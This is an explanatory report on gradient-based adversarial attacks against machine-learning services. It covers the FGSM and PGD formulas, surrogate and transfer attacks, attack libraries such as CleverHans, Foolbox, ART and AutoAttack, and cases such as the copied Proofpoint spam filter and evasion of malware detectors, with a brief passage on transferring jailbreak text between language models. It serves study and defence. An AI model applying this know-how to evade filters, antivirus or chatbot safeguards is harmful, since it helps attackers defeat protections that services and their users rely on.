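# Ready-made tools for gradient-based attacks and the threat to AI services

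## What a gradient-based attack needs

A gradient-based attack uses a machine-learning model's mathematics to find an input that the model gets wrong. Usually this is an ordinary input with a small alteration, such as a photograph in which every pixel has changed too little for the eye to notice, or a question to a chatbot followed by apparent gibberish. Researchers call this an adversarial example. These attacks matter to any company that runs a model as a service, whether it filters mail, checks faces or answers questions, because outsiders choose the inputs.

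NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attacks with altered inputs to 1988 and work on the simple classifiers inside spam filters to 2004. It credits two research groups with independently discovering in 2013 that following a gradient produces adversarial examples against neural networks too. For some years afterwards, an attacker had to know the method, write the code and have a copy of the target model. Free software libraries, downloadable models that can stand in for the target and, lately, AI agents now supply much of this. How much they add to the danger depends on which of an attacker's needs they meet.

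### Loss and gradient

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input x, such as an image's pixel values, and gives an output, such as a label. The loss, written L(θ, x, y), is a single number that measures how wrong the output is, where θ is the weights and y is the correct output. It is near zero for a confident, correct output and large for a confident, wrong one.

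The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers showing how the loss would respond to a slight change in each variable it depends on. During training, the developer's software repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to the weights and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel for an image. Brightening a pixel raises the loss if its entry is positive, and darkening it raises the loss if the entry is negative. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so anyone equipped to train a network already has most of the tools needed to attack it.

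Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to one line, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, as +1 or −1. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Each pixel therefore moves by ε in whichever direction increases the loss.

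A simple scorer shows why this works. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the image if the total is above zero. Every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and a certain image scores +0.5. The attacker lowers each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0, to −0.5, and the scorer rejects the image. A change of 0.01 is between two and three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

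Goodfellow and colleagues' general rule is that the score moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Both ε and m can be tiny if n is large. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, the same attack would shift the score by only 0.01 and fail.

Random noise of the same strength also does almost nothing. If the attacker tossed a coin to decide the direction of each pixel's change, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift in the score would be 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves with the gradient. The gradient gives the correct direction for each of the ten thousand pixels.

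The effect is just as strong on real data. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network that read all ten digits got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Both tests used a budget of a quarter of the full brightness range. Changes of that size are plainly visible, but people could still read the digits. A budget of 0.007 was enough to change the label a larger network gave to a photograph.

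They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear scorer above. Later work has undercut part of that explanation. According to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), a real image and its fast-gradient-sign counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, and the function bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. The pixel example is therefore exact for a linear scorer but only approximate for a deep network.

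The practical answer to the bends is to take small steps and compute the gradient afresh after each. This is projected gradient descent:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is a step size smaller than the whole budget, and the projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. The procedure as written is meant to cause any wrong answer. To get a particular wrong answer, an attacker lowers the loss for that answer instead.

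In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this loop from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The final losses were closely bunched, without outliers. From these results, the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. If they are right, an attacker of an ordinary image classifier gains little from ingenuity, because a short standard loop already finds something close to the worst input that gradients can find. Such a loop is easy to package as a ready-made tool.

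The same work used the attack as a defence. In adversarial training the developer runs the loop against the model during training and teaches the model the right answers for the attacked inputs:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Networks trained this way kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

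### Access and surrogate models

Both attack formulas contain the model's weights, θ, so an attacker without the weights cannot compute either one. NIST calls attackers white-box if they have full knowledge of a system, including its training data, and black-box if they have little or none, though they may still be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Gray-box covers the range between. Because gradient-based attacks depend on the weights, this report uses "white-box access" to mean the ability to read them. A commercial service that keeps its weights private is a black box to its customers.

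An attacker who cannot see inside the target model can prepare the input on a surrogate, a model the attacker does control. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* on MetaMind, an online company that trained classifiers to order. They uploaded a set of handwritten digits, and the company gave them access to a classifier trained on it, but not to its internals. Then, acting as the attacker, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, asked the service to label them, and trained a small network on the answers. They used that network's gradients to generate new images in the directions where its output was changing, had the service label those as well, and trained the network again. After doubling the set six times, they had 6,400 images.

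The resulting copy read only 67% of test digits correctly, against about 95% for the service's own model. Yet 78.72% of the adversarial examples prepared on it also fooled MetaMind, and a copy that started from 150 digits of a standard test set reached 84.24%. The same approach scored 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google. The MetaMind tests used an easy task and allowed large changes to pixels, up to 0.3 of the brightness range. They showed that an attacker needs a surrogate that errs on the same inputs as the target, which is much less demanding than matching the target's performance.

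The attacker does not have to build the surrogate either. They can use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, if it is similar enough to the target.

### Why attacks transfer, and when they do not

Transfer is the tendency of an attack prepared on one model to work on another. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to models trained for the same task ending up with similar weights, so that the same change to an input affects them all. When a deep network and a much simpler one both misclassified an attacked image of a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

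In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed, more specifically, that the models share non-robust features. These are patterns in the data that predict the label but that people do not perceive and a tiny change can reverse. To test this, they altered photographs slightly until a standard model gave each one a wrong label, then attached that label to the photograph. To a person, every altered picture looks mislabelled. A fresh network trained only on these pictures still scored 63.3% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. Attacks built on the original model also transferred most often to the network designs that learned most from the altered set, as the theory predicts, though the comparison covered only five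 designs.

According to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), how well an attack transfers depends on the target's sensitivity (the size of its gradients), how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's, and how smooth the surrogate's loss is. A simpler surrogate often works better, because an attack on a complicated one tends to exploit quirks that no other model has.

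To see how alignment matters in the pixel example, suppose the target is a second linear scorer whose weights are the same size as the surrogate's but match their signs on only some of the pixels. The attack lowers the target's score where the signs agree and raises it where they disagree. If they agree on 60% of the pixels, the score falls by 0.2, which is not enough to bring it from +0.5 to below zero. The verdict flips once agreement passes 75%. Alternatively, the attacker can keep the 60% surrogate and raise the budget from 0.01 to a little over 0.025. A bigger budget makes up for a worse surrogate but makes the change more visible.

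That trade also makes published transfer rates hard to interpret. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, note that the usual test lets each pixel change by up to 16 steps out of 255 and counts any wrong answer as a success. A change that large may spoil the picture for every model. When they allowed only 4 steps and required one chosen wrong label, most attacks almost never succeeded. They consider that test too strict for general use. When they kept the 4-step limit but counted any wrong answer, their own simple attack still beat a range of image-cleaning defences 80.4% of the time on average.

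An attack's success also depends on how the surrogate and target models were trained. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) prepared attacks on four surrogate designs and tested them on eight targets, with and without adversarial training for both surrogates and targets. The figures show the targets' accuracy under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
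|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarial training protected the targets against ordinary surrogates but left them badly exposed to surrogates with the same training. The budget was again 16 steps, so the caution of Wang and colleagues applies. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and found that the ranking did not predict which made good surrogates, with correlations from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack. Both findings can be true despite the apparent conflict, because the first compares models with adversarial training to models without it, and the second compares defended models with each other. Perhaps the kind of training matters and its degree of success does not.

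*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that attacks hardly transfer between models trained on labelled images and models trained by comparing images with one another.

For models that handle language, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) add in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an attack works on a second model depends on where it enters. Two models may compute the same answers from the same inputs in quite different ways internally. An attack on the input then works equally on both, but an attack on the first model's internal numbers works on the second only if their internals happen to align. They optimized jailbreak text on two models that accept both images and text, then tried it on 14 others. A single attack's success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and it tended to be higher where the models shared the same underlying language model.

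A service can be vulnerable even if its gradients are useless to an attacker. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained a small image classifier with reinforcement learning, which left it with small, erratic gradients. Its accuracy under projected gradient descent was 56%, compared with 5% for the same network with ordinary training. But an attacker could still fool it with adversarial examples found on an ordinary surrogate model.

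### Attacks that query the target

In a pure transfer attack, the attacker sends nothing to the target until the input is finished. A query attack uses no surrogate. The attacker submits an input, reads the answer, adjusts the input and submits it again. If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still search along the boundary between two labels. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

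Many attacks combine the two. The MetaMind attack used thousands of queries, all to build the surrogate. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) train a surrogate, attack it and submit the result to the target. If the attack fails, they add the target's answer to the surrogate's training data, narrow the region they search and repeat. They note that transfer alone does not guarantee success, but they proved that this loop succeeds within a fixed number of rounds, provided the surrogate can match the target closely and confidently on its training data.

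A thousand near-identical submissions leave a record, and the company under attack can limit them, charge for them or close the account. Papernot and colleagues were already worried about this in 2016 and looked for ways to make fewer queries. A pure transfer attack gives the company no such warning, because the attacker sends it nothing before the finished input.

### What the attacker must supply

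An attack therefore takes five things, and the ready-made tools replace them very unevenly.

1. Knowledge of the method. Someone has to know that the recipe exists, pick the version that suits the target and turn it into working code. A library replaces the coding. CleverHans, one of the first, offers the fast gradient sign method as a single function call, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). An AI agent, meaning a language model that runs programs and acts on the results, can take over much of the choosing and adapting as well.

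2. A model to read gradients from. Here a library is no help and a downloadable model is nearly everything, most of all when the service has built its product on that very model. An agent can find a surrogate or train one, but it cannot read weights that a company keeps to itself.

3. Computing power. None of the three provides it, though they change how much the attacker needs. The fast gradient sign method costs one gradient per input and projected gradient descent costs one per step. A downloaded model spares the attacker the much larger expense of training a surrogate, while an agent adds running costs of its own.

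4. Contact with the target. This may be an account, an upload form or a mailbox behind the filter. An agent can do the submitting, but only the service can open the door, and it can shut it again.

5. A way to tell whether the attack worked. A library measures success on the surrogate, which may mean little for the target. If the downloaded model is the same one the service runs, the attacker can test at home. Otherwise the attacker depends on what the service reveals, and an agent can read and grade those replies in bulk.

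Commoditization turns something that required a specialist into a standard product that many people can obtain and use. It can happen to one item on this list without happening to the others, and the difficulty of the whole attack then depends on the item that is still missing. For example, a free library is of little use against a service whose model is unlike any the attacker can download.

Seven cases between 2016 and 2026 show the change at different stages, in software for researchers, a mail filter, a phone maker's image matching, tools for artists, chatbots, commercial image services and AI agents. Five questions make them comparable:

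1. What did someone release?
2. What skill did it replace?
3. What did the attacker still have to supply?
4. How soon did other people use it?
5. How did the service answer?

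## Free attack libraries: CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

For the first few years, researchers published most gradient-based attacks as equations, often without usable code. Anyone who wanted to test a model had to program the attack first, and a mistake could weaken it. If the model withstood the attack, testers could not tell whether the model was robust or the attack was faulty. Free attack libraries began as a way to solve this problem, and their developers were mostly trying to help defenders.

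### From papers to function calls

The CleverHans project dates from September 2016, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software. Its first maintainers were Ian Goodfellow, one of the inventors of the fast gradient sign method, and Nicolas Papernot, the first author of the MetaMind attack. They named it after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, developers could use the library to generate attacked inputs for adversarial training, and researchers could use it to test their models against the same implementation of an attack, so that their results would be comparable. The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored the research, and Papernot held a Google fellowship.

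By 2018 CleverHans offered eleven attacks. One had won both attack contests at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017, and another came from a paper published in 2018. A new attack could therefore be available as a function call within a year of its publication.

Foolbox followed in June 2017, from the University of Tübingen. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, complained that the code for most known attacks was either unavailable or tied to a single framework, meaning the software in which a developer builds and trains a network. Their library worked with six frameworks and offered more than 15 attacks. They wanted to measure a model's robustness as the average size of the smallest change that fools it:

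R = average over x of [ min d(x, x + δ), where x + δ fools the model ]

Here d measures the distance between the original and the altered input. Nobody can find the true minimum for a realistic network, so Rauber and colleagues recommended running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change found. That only works if somebody has already programmed many attacks. German foundations, the German Research Foundation and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid for the work.

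IBM launched the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, in April 2018. The first release was meant to allow "rapid crafting and analysis of attacks and defense methods", according to *IBM Adversarial machine learning toolbox*, its page on PyPI, the standard download site for Python software. A few months later IBM announced a new version at Black Hat, a large security conference. In *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, IBM Research explained that the literature was worth collecting in one place because it had grown so quickly and was so scattered.

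IBM's programmers also improved some of the attacks they collected. One published method fools a classifier by changing only a few pixels, which it chooses by comparing every possible pair. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values and therefore about 11 billion pairs, which made the attack impractical on all but tiny images. The version in IBM's toolbox looks up the two largest entries in the gradient instead, so the search time grows in proportion to the number of values rather than its square.

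In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) list 18 attacks on a model's inputs, along with a range of defences. They also extended the toolbox beyond neural networks to decision trees and other older methods that companies often use on tables of business data. IBM gave the project to the Linux Foundation in 2020. By then, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, the library also covered poisoning (corrupting the training data), extraction (copying a model through its answers) and inference (recovering private facts about the training data). DARPA, the US military's research agency, has paid for part of the work.

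Later toolkits were partly built from earlier ones. Baidu's AdvBox took its six attack algorithms from the first version of Foolbox. Goodman, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Advbox*, added attacks that were closer to practical use. These targeted commercial cloud services and a face-recognition model, and included a printed T-shirt pattern that hid the wearer from an open-source person detector. They thought neither cloud companies nor traditional security firms were paying much attention to such attacks.

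The University of Cagliari in Italy had been in the field longer. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists two of its attack libraries alongside CleverHans. In August 2019 the university released secml, with Italian and EU funding. In *secml* (2019), Melis, Demontis and colleagues connected CleverHans's attacks to models built in a framework it did not then support, and added charts of how an attack progresses. In their demonstration, changing only the licence plate in a photograph of a racing car made the classifier label it a "tiger". They found the charts particularly useful for adjusting an attack's settings, the part that still took experience.

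### What a library takes over

Foolbox's PyPI page has an example that runs projected gradient descent at eight perturbation budgets in six lines of code. The user supplies a model, images and their correct labels, and gets back the altered images with a record of which ones fooled the model. The software computes the gradients, takes the steps, enforces the budget and checks the result, so a competent programmer who has never read the papers can do this in an afternoon.

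Connecting an attack to a model used to take separate work because each framework stores networks and computes gradients in its own way. The libraries hide these differences behind a common interface. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber et al., 2020) describes the third version of Foolbox, which also lets developers of new attacks write their code once and run it in several frameworks.

The libraries also include attacks for people who cannot access the target model's weights. Foolbox can combine one model's gradients with another model's predictions, which is the surrogate method Papernot and colleagues used on MetaMind. It also includes an attack that needs only the label the target returns. ART accepts any function that takes an input and returns a prediction, so the model behind the function can be a black box.

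Foolbox automatically searches for the smallest budget at which the fast gradient sign method succeeds, but it tunes only some of the settings of more complex attacks, to save computing time. In CleverHans, one of the strongest attacks had at least five settings, including the step size and the number of steps. Poorly chosen settings make an attack fail more often without producing an error message, so the model appears more robust.

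The six-line example has only a placeholder for the model. The user has to supply the model and data in the right form, and decide which mistake to aim for. Any success the software reports applies only to that model, so the user still has to judge whether the image would get past a company's upload filter or a human viewer.

### AutoAttack

Poor settings caused serious problems for the defenders the libraries were meant to help. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, told developers that if they benchmarked with CleverHans, they could be sure their models were robust to the best known attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested more than 50 defended models from 35 papers and found that almost all were weaker than their creators had reported. Even researchers who had tried to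 follow published testing guidelines had made mistakes. Croce and Hein attributed these to the need to retune attacks by hand for every new defence, so they built AutoAttack, a test that needs no tuning.

They began with projected gradient descent, the standard attack, and identified two common causes of failure. The first was the fixed step size. Large steps search widely but skip over the best inputs, while small ones can get stuck near the start. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, begins with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If too few of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best input found so far. The user chooses only the number of steps.

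The second cause was the loss. A classifier gives each label a score, z, and converts the scores to probabilities, p. Suppose the correct label scores 5 and the other two score 3 and 1. The correct label then gets a probability of about 87%. Now multiply every score by 100. The ranking is the same, so the model gives exactly the same answers as before, but the probability of the correct label is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the others to 0. The gradient of the usual loss is

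∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i ∇ₓz_i

where y is the correct label and the sum runs over the wrong ones. With p_y at 1 and the other probabilities at 0, every term vanishes. The attack has no direction to follow and fails, even though the model is no harder to fool than it was.

Croce and Hein's alternative uses the scores directly:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

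In the example this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5, so inflating the scores no longer protects the model. The model gives a wrong answer once the value rises above zero. Against one published defence for CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67% with the usual loss, but to 41.16% with a version of the new loss.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with both losses and adds two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Square Attack searches at random, using the model's scores instead of gradients. All four attacks keep the same settings for every model, and a model counts as robust on an image only if it withstands all of them.

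The variety matters because defences fail in different ways. The table compares the adversarially trained network of Mądry et al. with three defences from 2020, by Pang et al., Xiao et al. and Chan et al. Each figure is the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the model still labelled correctly.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
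|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.40 |
| Xiao | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |
| Chan | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.50 |

Pang's model would have seemed almost invulnerable to anyone who tested it with only the usual loss. FAB did not fool Xiao's model on any image it had classified correctly, but random search, which uses no gradients, cut the model's accuracy to about 20%. On Chan's model, random search was the least effective attack. Before AutoAttack, choosing the right attack for each model required understanding how its defence worked.

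On 49 models whose answers involve no randomness, AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The largest drop was from a reported 64.25% to zero, for a model that recognises handwritten digits. In the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that of the model's creators, who had run an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on defences that add randomness to the model. Accuracy was below the reported figure in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven.

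AutoAttack usually adds less than these results might suggest. The accuracy of the other 36 models changed by 10 points or less, and often by only two or three. Across the 43 models trained to resist small changes to every pixel, a well-chosen version of ordinary projected gradient descent with the new loss left an average accuracy of 50.47%, while Auto-PGD left 48.53%. This small difference fits the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues that a standard loop already finds nearly the worst input. The largest drops mostly involved defences that had made gradients hard to use without making the model much harder to fool. AutoAttack is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know which kind of defence a model has.

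An attacker can use AutoAttack as easily as a tester can, but the tester needs it more. A tester who chooses bad settings publishes a false result and may never find out, while an attacker sees the attack fail and tries something else. AutoAttack mostly saves the attacker time and expertise, and only when they have the model, because three of its four attacks cannot run without the weights. Croce and Hein had the weights of every model they tested, having downloaded the models, asked the researchers for them or retrained them from published code.

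Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as the minimum test that any new defence should have to pass, not as the ultimate attack. An adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence, can still do better. In 2018, IBM Research had named adaptive attackers as a key next step for its toolbox, noting that people had studied them mostly case by case.

These libraries targeted no single company, so there was no service to issue a fix. The closest thing to a response was the research community's adoption of AutoAttack as a standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that by 2022 a public leaderboard called RobustBench had used it to rank more than 120 defended models. The leaderboard also lists the best known accuracy figure for each model, so it can include results from attacks that beat AutoAttack. Croce and Hein had chosen AutoAttack's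 four attacks by hand. The 2022 paper introduces AutoAE, a method that assembles a combination of attacks automatically, using AutoAttack's components as building blocks.

### The libraries today

ART has since added AutoAttack and continues to add new work. Version 1.19 added two recently published attacks, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0*, and version 1.20 added support for newer models that locate objects in pictures. The latest release, 1.20.1, dates from July 2025. The library covers images, tables, audio and video, according to PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* page.

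Development of the two older libraries, CleverHans and Foolbox, has nearly stopped. CleverHans's last release, 4.0.0, came out in July 2021. A laboratory at the University of Toronto now maintains it and still promises "continual development" on the project's front page, but Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans* page lists no changes to the code over a full year. Foolbox's current release, 3.3.4, was more than two years old in June 2026, and Ecosyste.ms also found no changes to its code over a year. Foolbox's developers say they test it with PyTorch 1.10.1, which dates from 2021.

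ART also has a critical security flaw in every version up to 1.20.1, according to releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. One component loads model files unsafely, so a file from an untrustworthy source can carry hidden code onto the tester's machine.

Lack of maintenance harms an attack library less than it harms most software. The fast gradient sign method uses the same formula as in 2014, and it is mainly the library's connection to current frameworks that goes out of date. A programmer can repair that connection, and increasingly an AI agent can too. Limited coverage is a bigger problem, because these libraries were developed around classifiers, and attacks on chatbots were released in separate packages such as nanoGCG.

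People still download all three. Monthly counts stood at 1,707 for CleverHans and 13,827 for Foolbox, and pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page showed 27,716 for ART in the 30 days to June 2026. ART's total had reached 1.9 million. ART's count includes automated systems that download a new copy each time they test a piece of software, so these figures don't measure how many people downloaded the libraries. They also don't show what anyone did with the code.

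### The entry in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use or might use against AI systems. Its entry on ready-made attack code, *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations*, names CleverHans, ART and Foolbox as research libraries that an adversary can repurpose for attacks. The entry lists them among the resources an attacker may obtain while preparing, before any contact with the target.

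The ATLAS listing states only that adversaries "may" look for such code, which is true of anything free and public. It describes no incident in which a criminal used one of the three libraries, so it is weaker evidence of real attacks than security teams sometimes take an ATLAS listing to be. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, catalogues ART as a tool for making AI trustworthy. Both listings are accurate, because the same code can be used to test a model or to attack it.

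Academic use by outsiders is much easier to document, and it began early. *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification* (2018) describes an attack on networks that identify which model of camera took a photograph, which can help investigators trace an image's origin. The paper uses ready-made attacks from CleverHans, released less than two years earlier, to generate the altered images. The researchers trained the target network themselves, so they had access to its internals, which someone attacking a commercial service usually lacks.

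## A copied mail filter: Proofpoint, 2019

Proofpoint sells a mail filter that sits in front of a company's own mail server. It keeps the filter's models private, so an attack library cannot compute gradients on them. In 2019 Will Pearce and Nick Landers, consultants at Silent Break Security, found a way around this. The filter wrote its scores into message headers, the lines of technical information that mail programs normally hide. Pearce and Landers collected the scores, trained a copy of the model on them, and used the copy to find which words improved a message's score.

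### Building the copy

MITRE ATLAS divides the case into five steps. After noticing the scores, the researchers sent many emails through the filter and read the results from the headers. They checked how the different scores correlated and picked mlxlogscore, which seemed to reflect a message's overall safety. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They then trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in a message, ignoring their order. They searched this copy of the filter for influential words and found some odd ones, with "asset" and "tyson" scoring well and "software" and "unsub" scoring badly. Finally, they used these findings to write malicious emails, and the real filter gave these emails better scores.

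None of this required an account with Proofpoint. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the method relied on bounce messages. Unless a customer had set the filter to check that recipients existed, the filter would score a message to a made-up address and pass it on. The customer's mail server would then return the message to the sender with the scores still in the headers.

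Pearce and Landers presented their work on 7 September 2019 at DerbyCon, a security conference. Their talk, *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019), was about using machine learning for red teaming, the practice of attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points. Both men taught courses on offensive security, and they built their copy with ordinary machine-learning methods. The public code repository dates from 9 September. It holds the scored datasets as well as the code (Pearce and Landers, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, 2019).

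### How far it relied on gradients

Training the copy used gradients, as all such training does, but MITRE's account mentions no gradient with respect to the input, only that the researchers found the influential words "algorithmically". Simpler analysis would have been enough. With a copy on their own computer, they could add one word at a time to a message and see what happened:

effect of word j = s(x + word j) − s(x)

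Here s is the copy's score and x is the message. Testing 10,000 words this way takes 10,001 runs of a small network, none of which Proofpoint sees.

The result is a rough substitute for the gradient, which would give the effect of every word at once. Using the gradient saves a great deal of work on a photograph but very little on a list of words. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, classifies the case as an adversarial example. That is reasonable, but the attack depended mainly on the surrogate and may not have used an input gradient.

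Another case recorded by MITRE did use a gradient-based attack. Researchers used Kaspersky's antivirus product to label malicious and clean files, trained a surrogate on the labels, and wrote a gradient-based algorithm that altered malware until the surrogate missed it. Most of the altered files also got past Kaspersky's model. The researchers had an extra advantage because part of the product ran on the user's machine, where it measured each file before sending the results to the model in the cloud. By reverse-engineering that part, they learned what information the model received.

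### Why the score mattered

Anyone can collect emails to train a spam filter, but labels are harder to get. Even careful labelling by hand would show only what people consider spam, which does not always match the output of Proofpoint's model. The headers gave Pearce and Landers the model's output for every message they sent, at no charge.

A numerical score is also much more informative than a verdict. Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores below 500, and a certain message scores 700. Adding one word lowers the score to 690, while adding a different word instead raises it to 720. A sender who sees the scores learns the effect of both words from three messages, while a sender who sees only that all three got through learns almost nothing. In principle, a score from 1 to 999 can carry about ten bits of information, compared with one bit for a verdict. An attack can succeed using verdicts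 alone, as the one on MetaMind showed, but Papernot and colleagues needed thousands of queries and a method for choosing them.

Pearce and Landers published the datasets, so later users could skip collecting the data as well as the programming. Anyone could train the same copy without sending any emails. But that copy would imitate the filter as it was in 2019, and an attacker who wanted a copy of the current filter would have to find a company whose server still returned the scores.

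Some leaks let attackers work without a surrogate. In another of MITRE's cases, researchers turned on detailed logging in Cylance's antivirus software, which showed them how it scored a file's reputation. They discovered a second model that could override the first by rating a file favourably. They then manually combined malware with features of known good files.

### Proofpoint's reply

The flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities on 30 March 2020, nearly seven months after the talk. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) lists the product as affected up to 8 September 2019, the day after the talk. Proofpoint stated that all versions were affected, so that date does not mark a repair. The catalogue files the flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", a category meant for programming errors, which suggests that its existing categories were poorly suited to model copying.

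Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the same figure, along with a medium rating of 4.3 on an older version of the scale. Proofpoint classed the attack as difficult, with a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. Its rating therefore reflects the leak of the filter's scores but not any malicious mail that gets through as a result.

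Proofpoint's main argument was that Pearce and Landers had copied one component among several. The engine they copied, MLX, detects only spam, and other parts of the product line handle malware. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy trained on a batch of collected messages would not match it. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes. It advised customers to turn on the check for nonexistent recipients and told them they could remove the score header.

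Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it described mlxlogscore as an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam. MITRE concludes that the emails bypassed the filter because they received better scores, which does not follow if a different value determined what was blocked. Raising an interim score may well have helped, but MITRE does not report how many messages reached an inbox. The case is good evidence that outsiders could copy part of a commercial filter and weaker evidence that they could defeat the whole product.

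Few people seem to have used the code. Ecosyste.ms' *Proof-Pudding* page shows 77 bookmarks and five copies as of November 2024, and no changes to the repository since April 2020. Neither MITRE nor Proofpoint reports any criminal use.

### Surrogates for malware detectors in 2026

The Proofpoint case lacks success rates, but recent research measured them for attacks on antivirus products. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, copied 11 real products that report only whether a file is classified as malicious. The copies agreed with the products on 97.43% of files, and malware altered using the copies escaped detection 83.78% of the time on average. The tests covered only scans of files at rest, whereas real products can also monitor a program as it runs.

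Yang and colleagues found that an antivirus verdict usually depends on a few short stretches of a file, so a copy can agree with the product on most files and still be wrong about altered ones. If an attacker changes one of those stretches, the product may miss the file while an ordinary copy still flags it, because the rest looks the same. If the attacker instead adds harmless-looking material, the copy may pass the file while the product still detects the original malware. The researchers therefore probed the products to find out which parts of each file mattered, and trained their copies to predict those parts along with the verdict. Recovering this detail, which the verdict alone doesn't reveal, took an average of 67 queries per file, or at least eight million for the roughly 120,000 malicious files in their collection.

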